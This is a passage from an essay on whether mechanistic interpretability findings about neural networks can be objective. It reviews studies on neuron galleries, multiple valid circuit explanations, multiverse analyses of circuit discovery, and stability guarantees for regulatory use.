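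The atlas nevertheless led to a testable discovery. One picture in the region for "great white shark" looked partly like a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, changing the classification to the intended category in about two in five images. The researchers had selected their examples, and stressed that not all comparisons of categories reveal such patches.

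This success supports specific claims about which things the network confuses, but it helps less in choosing between maps. Carter and colleagues concede that atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare, so a regulator could not use them to see what an update had changed inside the model.

### The same neuron with three meanings

Researchers who study language models more often use a simpler display, a gallery of top-activating examples. They run the model on many texts, rank the texts by how strongly they activate a neuron or feature, and look at the top ten or so. If these texts share something, a natural conclusion is that the neuron or feature responds to it.

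*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that this conclusion can be badly wrong. BERT is a language model that represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers, which the paper treats as neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. Among sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

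To see how common this was, the researchers mixed sets of ten top sentences with sets of ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing which type it was. They also judged top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
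| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The sentences that activated a neuron most strongly usually had something in common, but each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets. A direction chosen at random looked just as meaningful as a neuron, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is little evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent it.

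Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, each dataset covers only a small part of what people write, and the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's space of possible sentences. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in some direction are often neighbours and resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others, with individual averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

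Top examples are also often outliers. Among the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others supplied 48% of all top activations. The illusion persisted without these outliers, however.

Some directions in BERT may still have a stable meaning. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activity rose. Within any one dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs they examined. It held across all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than chance would produce. A gallery of ten sentences is a poor way to find these cases, because sentences usually have several things in common.

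### What kind of image a gallery is

A gallery of a neuron's top examples looks like mechanical objectivity. Software ranks the texts by a fixed rule, nobody retouches them, and anyone with the same model and texts will get the same ten examples. But when people label the neuron, they treat those ten as showing the type, which belongs to truth-to-nature. Albinus defended his choice of specimen with long experience of skeletons, whereas the ranking rule picks the strongest examples, which may not be typical. Naming the pattern also requires judgment, as reading Grashey's images did, but Grashey warned his readers how his images could mislead them.

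Researchers have since tried several remedies. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that predict a particular next word, which the researchers expect to behave more consistently than others. They drew their examples from the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources, and found that each set of top examples came from at least two sources. They acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active only in one kind of text.

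Mixing sources is a weaker safeguard than comparing them. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten values from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other. In those cases, a single top-ten gallery drawn from both datasets would have shown only the pattern from the dataset with the higher values.

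Another remedy is to show more than the passages that activate a feature most strongly, much as Grashey printed unusual but healthy bones. Some automatic labelling methods also include passages that activate the feature only weakly or not at all. A count like the one Bricken and colleagues made for their Arabic feature avoids relying on a few selected examples.

The BERT study did not test sparse autoencoder features, which may have several meanings less often than BERT's neurons did. But if a feature did have several meanings, its top examples from a single dataset could look as convincing as neuron 221's. A regulator who receives a gallery should therefore ask which texts it came from, and have someone repeat the ranking on texts from the setting where the model will be used. Ten Wikipedia sentences would have been enough to cast doubt on the label "song titles" for neuron 221.

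## Whether a network's behaviour has one correct mechanistic explanation

Researchers look inside networks partly because any given task has many possible algorithms, and behaviour alone doesn't show which one a network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this as a common motivation for the field. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme case with two tiny networks, one in which signals loop back and one in which they only travel forwards. Measured at a certain delay, the two networks relate inputs to outputs in exactly the same way, so no number of such measurements can tell them apart. But recording one internal unit as well gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

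That experiment had only two candidates, both written down. The two analysts who reported "early layers" and "late layers" had no such list, and they disagreed even though both looked inside the network. One of them may have made a mistake, but it is also possible that both explanations pass every test the field has, so the tests give no reason to prefer either.

### When two explanations conflict

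Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if the data, together with the model's assumptions, allow only one set of values for its parameters. For example, a model is not identifiable if the data show only that its two parameters add up to five. By analogy, a way of explaining networks is identifiable if only one explanation of a given behaviour can meet its standards.

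Explanations can differ without conflicting, because they may answer different questions or simplify in different ways. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a strategy for simplifying the network but describe different computations. Incompatible explanations may describe different algorithms, or they may place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

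Researchers rarely say that they expect a single explanation, but their wording suggests it. Méloux and colleagues collected phrases such as "discover the circuit" from well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect object task.

Researchers use two main strategies to explain a network's behaviour, each with its own standard. Some first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. The circuit should make the same predictions as the full network, and the interpretation should fit the activity of the parts. Others start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. They test each candidate place with an interchange intervention, in which they replace the activity there with activity from another input, make the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compare the network's output with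 the algorithm's. The match is perfect if the outputs always agree.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies on networks small enough that they could try every option. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

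They first searched for circuits by testing whether each possible sub-network still computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. 85 sub-networks did so without error. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, a simple operation such as AND or OR on the values of earlier neurons. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

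Next, the researchers started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Of the 56 short formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and NOT, they tested only two on this network. Both matched it perfectly under interchange interventions, each in several places. The researchers counted 159 distinct perfect mappings between the two formulas and the network, excluding any already contained in a broader mapping.

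Méloux and colleagues show how a handful of neurons can have hundreds of interpretations by listing all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a second network of the same size. Interpreting a neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a boundary, with activity below it counted as 0 and activity above it as 1. One neuron in the second hidden layer has three levels of activity, so the boundary can go in either of two places.

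| Inputs to the network | Activity of the neuron | Value with the boundary at 0.151 | Value with the boundary at 0.397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one input is 1 | Below 0.151 | 0 | 0 |
| Both inputs are 0 | Between 0.151 and 0.397 | 1 | 0 |
| Both inputs are 1 | Above 0.397 | 1 | 1 |

With the lower boundary, the neuron detects that the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses its value to produce XOR. With the higher boundary, the same neuron detects that both inputs are 1, while a neighbouring neuron computes XOR and the output neuron copies it. Both accounts fit the recorded activity, but they differ on which neuron matters. Other interpretations are possible because some gates differ only for combinations of values that the earlier neurons never produce.

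Larger networks had far more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on more logic gates at once significantly reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, after which the researchers found no clear change. They had expected some decrease because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity.

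Language models are much larger and are trained on many more tasks, so these results do not show which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues studied a slightly more realistic network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209.

The totals also include both compatible and conflicting explanations. A sub-network may be able to compute XOR by itself even if the full network does not rely on it, and several sub-networks may have this ability. They conflict only when someone calls one of them *the* circuit behind the behaviour. The two interpretations of the three-level neuron do conflict, because the output neuron cannot both depend on that neuron alone and ignore it.

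### Matching any network to any algorithm

The 159 mappings used particular groups of neurons. In language models, information is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activity into new variables, a conversion called an alignment map, and then match some of these variables with the steps of an algorithm. Under a theory called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the matched variables have the same effects in both.

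Most researchers allow only linear alignment maps, roughly speaking those that rotate the activity without bending it. The theory itself does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit any network can match any algorithm for the task perfectly. The proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
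2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so that no information about the input is lost.
3. Every layer can produce every output if its activity has suitable values.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show why the result holds. If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, a complicated enough map can identify the network's input and calculate the algorithm's intermediate result from it. If the layer can produce every output, the map can also convert an altered intermediate result back into activity that leads to the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

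This also happens in practice, even when the fifth assumption is false. Sutter and colleagues tested open language models from the Pythia family against a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. The algorithm checks whether the second half of a sentence repeats the order of the names. Using another neural network as the alignment map, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models that had random weights and had learned nothing.

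The choice of map can also change where a computation seems to happen. In a small network that compares two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the intermediate results are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Two analysts could therefore disagree about where the intermediate results are only because they assumed different things about how networks store information.

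A perfect match found with an unrestricted map is thus very weak evidence about the mechanism. But the proof only shows that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the match became poor. An analyst can detect some empty explanations by testing them on new data.

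Linear maps were more informative. As one of the larger models learned the task, the linear match improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear assumption, but that they cannot justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

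### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers can extract several circuits from a language model and test whether the differences between them matter, though nobody can list every circuit. Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. A model receives a random sequence of words, part of which is later repeated, and has to continue the repetition. For example, the correct continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is "D".

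The task stays the same whichever words appear in it. The researchers prepared four sets of words, from rare to very common, and a fifth set that mixed them. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits for each model and word set, each time with new words from that set, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction software removed a connection if doing so changed the model's output by less than a fixed threshold.

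The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from different word sets shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Circuits from the same set overlapped slightly more, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher with only these results could have reported that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

Makou and colleagues then tested how these differences affect copying. They started with the connections present in all five conditions and added those found for only one word set. Depending on the model, the added connections improved copying for the other word sets 81% to 97% as much as for their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly the circuits' full accuracy. Circuits also varied when extracted repeatedly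 from the same word set. In the largest model, only about a quarter of connections appeared in all three extractions, but each circuit worked about as well on the data from the other extractions as on its own.

The researchers conclude that the software finds one member of an equivalence class, a group of circuits that differ in structure but can replace one another. Which member it finds depends on small differences in the input.

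Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a difference, since otherwise failing to find one would mean little. As a positive control, they trained small models on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs. They first disabled components directly and confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of six models. Their usual procedure then detected the difference in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

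The circuits were less interchangeable than the phrase "equivalence class" suggests. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits from more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits from rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others. The evidence for one shared mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that any two circuits are equally good. The study also treated each connection as a whole, so it could not detect specialisation at particular positions in the text or among features inside a component.

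Other differences between circuits may matter more. Mahale varied the analyst's choices rather than the words, and reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

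### Accepting more than one explanation

One response is pluralism, the view that a complex system may need several explanations. Some of these belong to different levels. In the indirect object task, one explanation is that the model completes the sentence with the name that occurs only once, another gives the steps for finding this name, and a third lists the attention heads involved. All three can be true, and each is observer-independent in the sense that anyone who asks the same question at the same level should get the same answer.

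This kind of pluralism does not help with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the level fixed. They do mention that rival descriptions coexist in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of classical mechanics assume different basic quantities but lead to the same predictions.

A weight of mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k* shows how this works. Let *q* be its distance from the resting position, with dots for rates of change. The Lagrangian form describes the weight by its position and velocity:

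$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{q}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot{q}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m\ddot{q} = -kq$$

The Hamiltonian form uses position and momentum *p*, and has two simpler equations in place of one:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad \dot{q} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot{p} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = -kq$$

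The first of these makes momentum equal to mass times velocity. Substituting this into the second gives the Lagrangian result again. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can or should always single out one theory in such cases.

For the spring, the answer matters little, because physicists can translate any statement about velocity into one about momentum, and both forms predict the same motion after any push. The content the two forms share does not depend on which one someone prefers.

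The rival accounts of the XOR circuit have no such translation. On one account, the output neuron reverses the value of the three-level neuron and ignores its neighbour, while on the other it copies the neighbour and ignores the three-level neuron. Forcing the neighbour to a different value should therefore change the output on the second account but not on the first, so this experiment would rule out at least one of them. Both accounts passed the consistency test because it considered only activity that occurs on ordinary inputs.

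The copying circuits are closer to the spring case. They have no exact translation either, but they share a set of connections and have nearly the same effect on the output. If this holds up, analysts who find different circuits may still reach the same conclusion about the class of circuits that share these features. A report could then name the class and the tests that define it, and treat each circuit as an example.

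### Settling for prediction and control

A pragmatist would ask what the explanation is for. If it predicts how the network will behave and helps people control the network, it may not matter that another explanation does too.

Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with a dispute about a method that intervenes on directions in a network's activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had warned that such an intervention can activate a dormant pathway, one the network does not normally use, and that the resulting explanation would then misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model. The two sides were partly judging the explanation by different goals.

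On the pragmatic view, only the predictions and the effects of interventions need to be the same for every observer. This standard can be quite demanding, since it excludes the alignment map that matched the algorithm perfectly on familiar names but failed on new ones. But the standard depends heavily on which predictions people test. Two explanations that agree on every input tried so far may still disagree on an untried one. This is a serious weakness for a safety case, where an explanation is most useful when it supports a claim about situations that the tests did not cover.

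### Requiring more of an explanation

Another response is to tighten the standards so that fewer explanations pass, for example by preferring the simplest circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. Researchers could agree by adopting a purely conventional rule, such as taking the first circuit in alphabetical order, but they would learn nothing more about the network.

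Better standards rule out explanations based on facts about the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for everything in the network and give causal evidence that the parts it leaves out do not matter. They also cite a neuroscience-inspired proposal to accept an explanation only after it passes several kinds of test.

He and colleagues make claims easier to test by splitting them up. They patch a set of attention heads at the last word of a prompt with activity from a second prompt that has a different answer. The set counts as sufficient if the model then gives the second prompt's answer in more than 90% of cases. One successful set of three is enough to show that at most three heads are sufficient, and finding another such set does not contradict this. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient is much harder, because it requires ruling out every individual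 head and every pair.

The researchers tested claims of both kinds on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was sufficient, with at most a 5% risk of confirming a false one. They also confirmed all 118 claims that no smaller set was sufficient, although ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

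He and colleagues examined five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed. For the indirect object task, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads in each model was sufficient at a 90% threshold. Non-identifiability is therefore not inevitable, even in a language model. But the result covers only which heads carry the answer at the last word, not how the model worked it out. It also depends on the threshold, since at 95% some of the models needed three heads.

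Stricter criteria can therefore make a circuit or its size independent of the observer, if everyone uses the same intervention and threshold. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, but the choice of criteria still needs its own justification.

### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises contains its own explanation, and they reject the idea that researchers can only choose among useful stories. They call the idealised version of this explanation the "ur-explanation". An account that only reproduces the network's outputs is behaviourally faithful. To be explanatorily faithful, it must match the ur-explanation step by step.

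Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science. It holds that scientific theories' many accurate predictions about things nobody has yet observed would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. They apply this reasoning first to networks, which also succeed on new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activity in successive layers, including under interventions, it is probably close to the network's own explanation.

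This excludes some of the empty explanations. A model with random weights has learned no structure, so matching it perfectly to an algorithm cannot reveal any. Requiring correct predictions at every layer is also stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which compares only final outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument supports this less strongly. It would be surprising if a false explanation predicted everything correctly, but less so if two explanations did, each describing part of the truth. For the XOR networks, many explanations fit equally well under the tests applied.

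They could reply that these explanations are too coarse. The three-level neuron seems to have two meanings only because the researchers insisted on reading it as 0 or 1. A description of all three levels would show what both readings leave out and match the activity better than either. But each such refinement makes the account longer and closer to the raw numbers, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves want explanations short enough for people to understand.

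If they are right, the network's own explanation is independent of observers, and a researcher's account can be closer to it or further away. But researchers cannot look up the ur-explanation and compare their accounts with it. They have to judge how close an account is from the accuracy of its predictions and the results of their interventions, which is also the evidence a pragmatist would ask for.

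## Objectivity as a fixed procedure

A regulator who cannot look up a network's own explanation could instead tell analysts exactly how to search for one. She would prescribe the prompts, the metric, the threshold and the software, and accept the result. This is objectivity in the procedural sense. Let *R* be a rule that turns a network *M* and a set of inputs *D* into a finding. The rule is procedurally objective if any two people *i* and *j* who follow it correctly get the same output:

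$$R_i(M, D) = R_j(M, D)$$

A finding can satisfy this definition and still be false, as the company's faulty script showed. The definition also requires a rule that settles every choice. A specification meets this requirement, so a computer can carry it out, and everyone who runs it on the same weights gets the same circuit. The instruction "use activation patching" is too vague, because two people could follow it with different prompts.

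### Why experts adopt rules

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter concluded that experts usually give up their discretion in favour of rules when outsiders distrust them and are powerful enough to object.

His main American example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. A 1936 law allowed federal flood control only where the benefits exceeded the costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged the Corps' figures, and in response the engineers made their rules for counting benefits increasingly detailed and uniform. British actuaries of the 1850s were in a stronger position. When a parliamentary committee sought standard calculations to show which life insurers were sound, leading actuaries answered that no formula could replace an experienced professional's judgment.

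A rule helps people who do not know or trust each other, because someone who is not an engineer can check whether an engineer followed it. It also protects the official who applies it. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

Interpretability researchers who work for AI companies resemble the Corps more than the actuaries. They don't belong to an old and respected profession, and their employers profit from reassuring findings, so a regulator has good reason to want them to follow rules.

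The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the rule that fixes the output. Glassbox, an open-source toolkit, drafts technical documentation for the EU AI Act from circuits. It scores each circuit, with a pass mark of 0.65. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the developer chose the number. According to the toolkit's legal notice, its grades from A to D have no official status and rest on a single test prompt. The documentation also gives Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task a score of 0.64, but the stated formula and inputs give 0.36.

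### Thousands of rules and nine answers

Mahale's August 2026 study measured how much the results depend on the choice of rule, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Mahale identified seven kinds of analytic choice, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every option from a published implementation so that a competent analyst could defend each one. He preregistered the study by publishing a timestamped plan before running the main analysis.

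The grid contained 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a claim. A short program translated each circuit into a statement of its location in the network and its size, for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The program always produced the same statement for the same circuit.

Each of the 7,561 specifications is procedurally objective by itself. Together they produced nine different claims. Mahale summarised the disagreement with two numbers. The modal share is the proportion of specifications that support the commonest claim. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different claims. If *n*<sub>c</sub> of *N* specifications support claim *c*, then

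$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}, \qquad F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} \approx 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{n_c}{N}\right)^2$$

The modal share was 41.1%, so the probability that two random specifications both support the most common claim is 0.411², or about 0.169. Agreement on the other eight claims adds about 0.100, so the total probability of agreement is 0.268 and the flip rate is 73.2%. If all nine claims had been equally common, the flip rate would have been 89%.

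The two most common claims place the behaviour in the early layers and in the late layers. They contradict each other because the program gives every circuit exactly one location. A company that wanted to monitor the mechanism would put its monitor in a different place depending on which claim it accepted. But in Wang and colleagues' account, information about the repeated name passes through several groups of heads before the name movers in the last layers use it, so two analysts could each have found part of one long mechanism and reported that part as its location.

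### What standardising would achieve

The evaluation metric affected the claims more than any other choice. If everyone used the same metric, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. A regulator who prescribed only the metric would remove less than a fifth of the disagreement.

Circuit size matters more. The rule for setting thresholds determined size, which was not one of the seven choices, and the circuits ranged from ten to 10,000 connections. Because the claims mention size, a very small circuit and a very large one produce different claims even if they lie in the same layers. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size. For reference, he calculated the flip rate for null circuits, which indicates how much claims would differ if discovery had found nothing.

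| Connections in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate of null circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27.5% led to different claims. Removing size from the wording as well lowers this to 27.1%, still above the limit Mahale set in advance. No same-size pair of circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to different claims, but about 45% of same-size pairs of smaller circuits did.

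The comparison with null circuits is partly encouraging because real circuits with up to 200 connections disagreed less than null ones, so the discovery methods were detecting something about the network. Null circuits with 1,000 or more connections all produce the same claim, presumably because samples that large are spread over the layers in the same way.

The study has serious limits. It covers one small model and one task. Mahale discarded 52.3% of the specifications because they produced no claim, and the losses were uneven, so some metrics are overrepresented among the specifications that remain. One of the seven discovery objectives documented in the software did not run on the software's own standard example. Mahale also left out a defensible ablation method that the software lacks. He therefore calls the flip rate a lower bound, but additional specifications could also have agreed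 with the most common claim and lowered the rate. He has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, with 924 cells, and promised to publish the result whatever it is, but he had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Reading the share as support

Mahale's design is a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis. It addresses a weakness of single results. *Multicurious* (Short, 2026), a guide to the method, explains that every choice in an analysis implies tests that nobody ran, which the usual corrections ignore. The statisticians Gelman and Loken called this "invisible multiplicity".

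Researchers disagree about what the resulting numbers mean. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes people who use the multiverse to estimate an effect from people who use it only to see which choices matter, and finds that scholars tend towards the second view. That view seems right for Mahale's data, because no human analysts took part and nobody knows how often they would choose each setting. A 41.1% share does not mean that the claim is 41.1% likely to be true, or that 41.1% of analysts would report it. Adding more options of one kind would change the share even if the network stayed the same.

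Some of the specifications may also answer different questions. Nettle, in *The place of sensitivity in your analysis strategy*, says a set of specifications should include only tests of the same research question. Different ways of corrupting a prompt can reveal different parts of a mechanism, so part of the flip rate may come from analysts asking different questions. That explanation would not help the regulator much if the documents describe all the answers in the same words.

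Mahale turns the modal share into a test for whether a company may file a claim:

1. The company declares the set of defensible specifications and cites a source for every option.
2. It publishes the code that translates circuits into claims.
3. It calculates the modal share and the flip rate.
4. It may file the commonest claim if the modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator tolerates.
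5. It reports how many specifications it discarded and how the results differ between subgroups.

The claim about GPT-2 small would pass only if the regulator tolerated disagreement from 58.9% of specifications. The test's advantage is that she does not have to decide which analyst chose the right settings.

But the company still declares the set, and the table shows how it could exploit this. If it considered only circuits with 5,000 connections or more, every specification would agree and the claim would pass at any tolerance. Null circuits of that size also agree perfectly, so the claim would contain no information about the mechanism. The regulator could prevent this by requiring that real circuits agree clearly more often than null ones.

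### Whether the different circuits do the same job

Differences in structure may not matter if the circuits can replace one another, as the copying circuits of Makou and colleagues largely could. In Mahale's comparison, half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their combined connections. Mahale checked whether the circuits were interchangeable by comparing them prompt by prompt. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits tended to succeed equally often, but not on the same prompts.

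The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Mahale | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between circuits | The analyst's settings | The words in the prompts |
| What stayed fixed | The task and its prompt format | The discovery procedure |
| Discovery method | Attribution, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients | Removing connections one at a time and measuring the effect |
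| Models | GPT-2 small | Five Pythia models |
| Tasks | Indirect object | Copying; subject–verb agreement |

The discovery method probably matters a great deal. When Makou and colleagues tried an attribution method at the same circuit sizes, its circuits in their larger models recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for their main method. Many of Mahale's circuits were also weak, with accuracy ranging from 51% to 95% across sizes. Guessing between two names would achieve about 51%. Circuits that hardly work cannot be expected to agree on individual prompts.

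This does not explain everything, since kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the accurate circuits. However, two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of prompts if their errors are unrelated (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa then depends on a few errors, and a low kappa shows only that the two circuits' errors rarely coincide.

The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence on the other side. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model. Their circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, so unrelated errors would produce agreement of roughly 79% to 92%. Their case for interchangeable circuits therefore depends on the transfer tests, in which connections found with one set of words also helped with the others. They found similar results for subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or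 "are" despite a misleading noun between the subject and the verb.

Both findings may be correct, because circuits found by applying one careful procedure to different words can be interchangeable even if circuits found by different procedures are not. Mahale's comparison is closer to the regulator's problem, because her two analysts chose different settings. To settle the matter, someone would have to run the transfer tests on circuits that come from different procedures but all reproduce the behaviour well.

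### Reporting a circuit as an estimate

One constructive reply is to treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) do in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, rather than as a fact that the software reads off the network. A connection's effect varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers want its average effect over all prompts of a certain kind, but they can test only some of them. They then apply a cut-off to the average to decide whether to include the connection, so a tiny change in an average near the cut-off can reverse the decision.

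When effects in GPT-2 small were calculated exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With a fast approximation that many researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To see how this affects circuits, they used the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. They created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats, and ran the whole discovery process on each. On average across three models and three tasks, any two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of their combined connections.

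Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct must name a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit that overlapped with the median circuit on only 9% of their combined connections. Yet six of the seven combinations had nearly the same error rate, about 20%, so error rate could not have been used to identify the best one. On the indirect object task the overlap was as low as 7%, but the circuits there were all bad explanations, since each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

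Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report such figures with every circuit. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap under the bootstrap exceeds 80%, a threshold their own average of 56% would not meet. They also recommend varying the settings and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular ones.

Some of the variation comes from the method and some from the network, and only the first kind will disappear as methods improve. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates the two. The usual attribution method follows the network in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and weights every step equally. The paper's version weights each step by how much the connection's activity changes during it. The circuits it found were at least as stable across samples, and often more stable.

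Differences between sentence templates persisted. In GPT-2 small, circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups that barely overlapped, depending on the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model actually uses different circuits for different phrasings, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues found about 80% overlap after paraphrasing the prompts, but they averaged circuits over whole datasets, which can hide such groups. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences. Prescribing a set of templates would give everyone the same circuit, but the choice of templates would also determine which of the model's mechanisms they found.

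### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and guarantee a form of stability. Their method works with any discovery software:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability.
2. Run the discovery software on what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Include a component if it enters in more than a certain proportion of runs, such as 95%. Exclude it if it stays out equally often. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

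The researchers proved that, with 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would change if somebody added, removed or replaced up to *r* examples. With a deletion probability *p* and a required proportion *τ*, the number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Their default for image models (*p* = 0.6, *τ* = 0.95) gives 1.17, which the formula rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. They reached 59 changes with larger datasets, but the formula then requires each run to delete about 99% of the examples.

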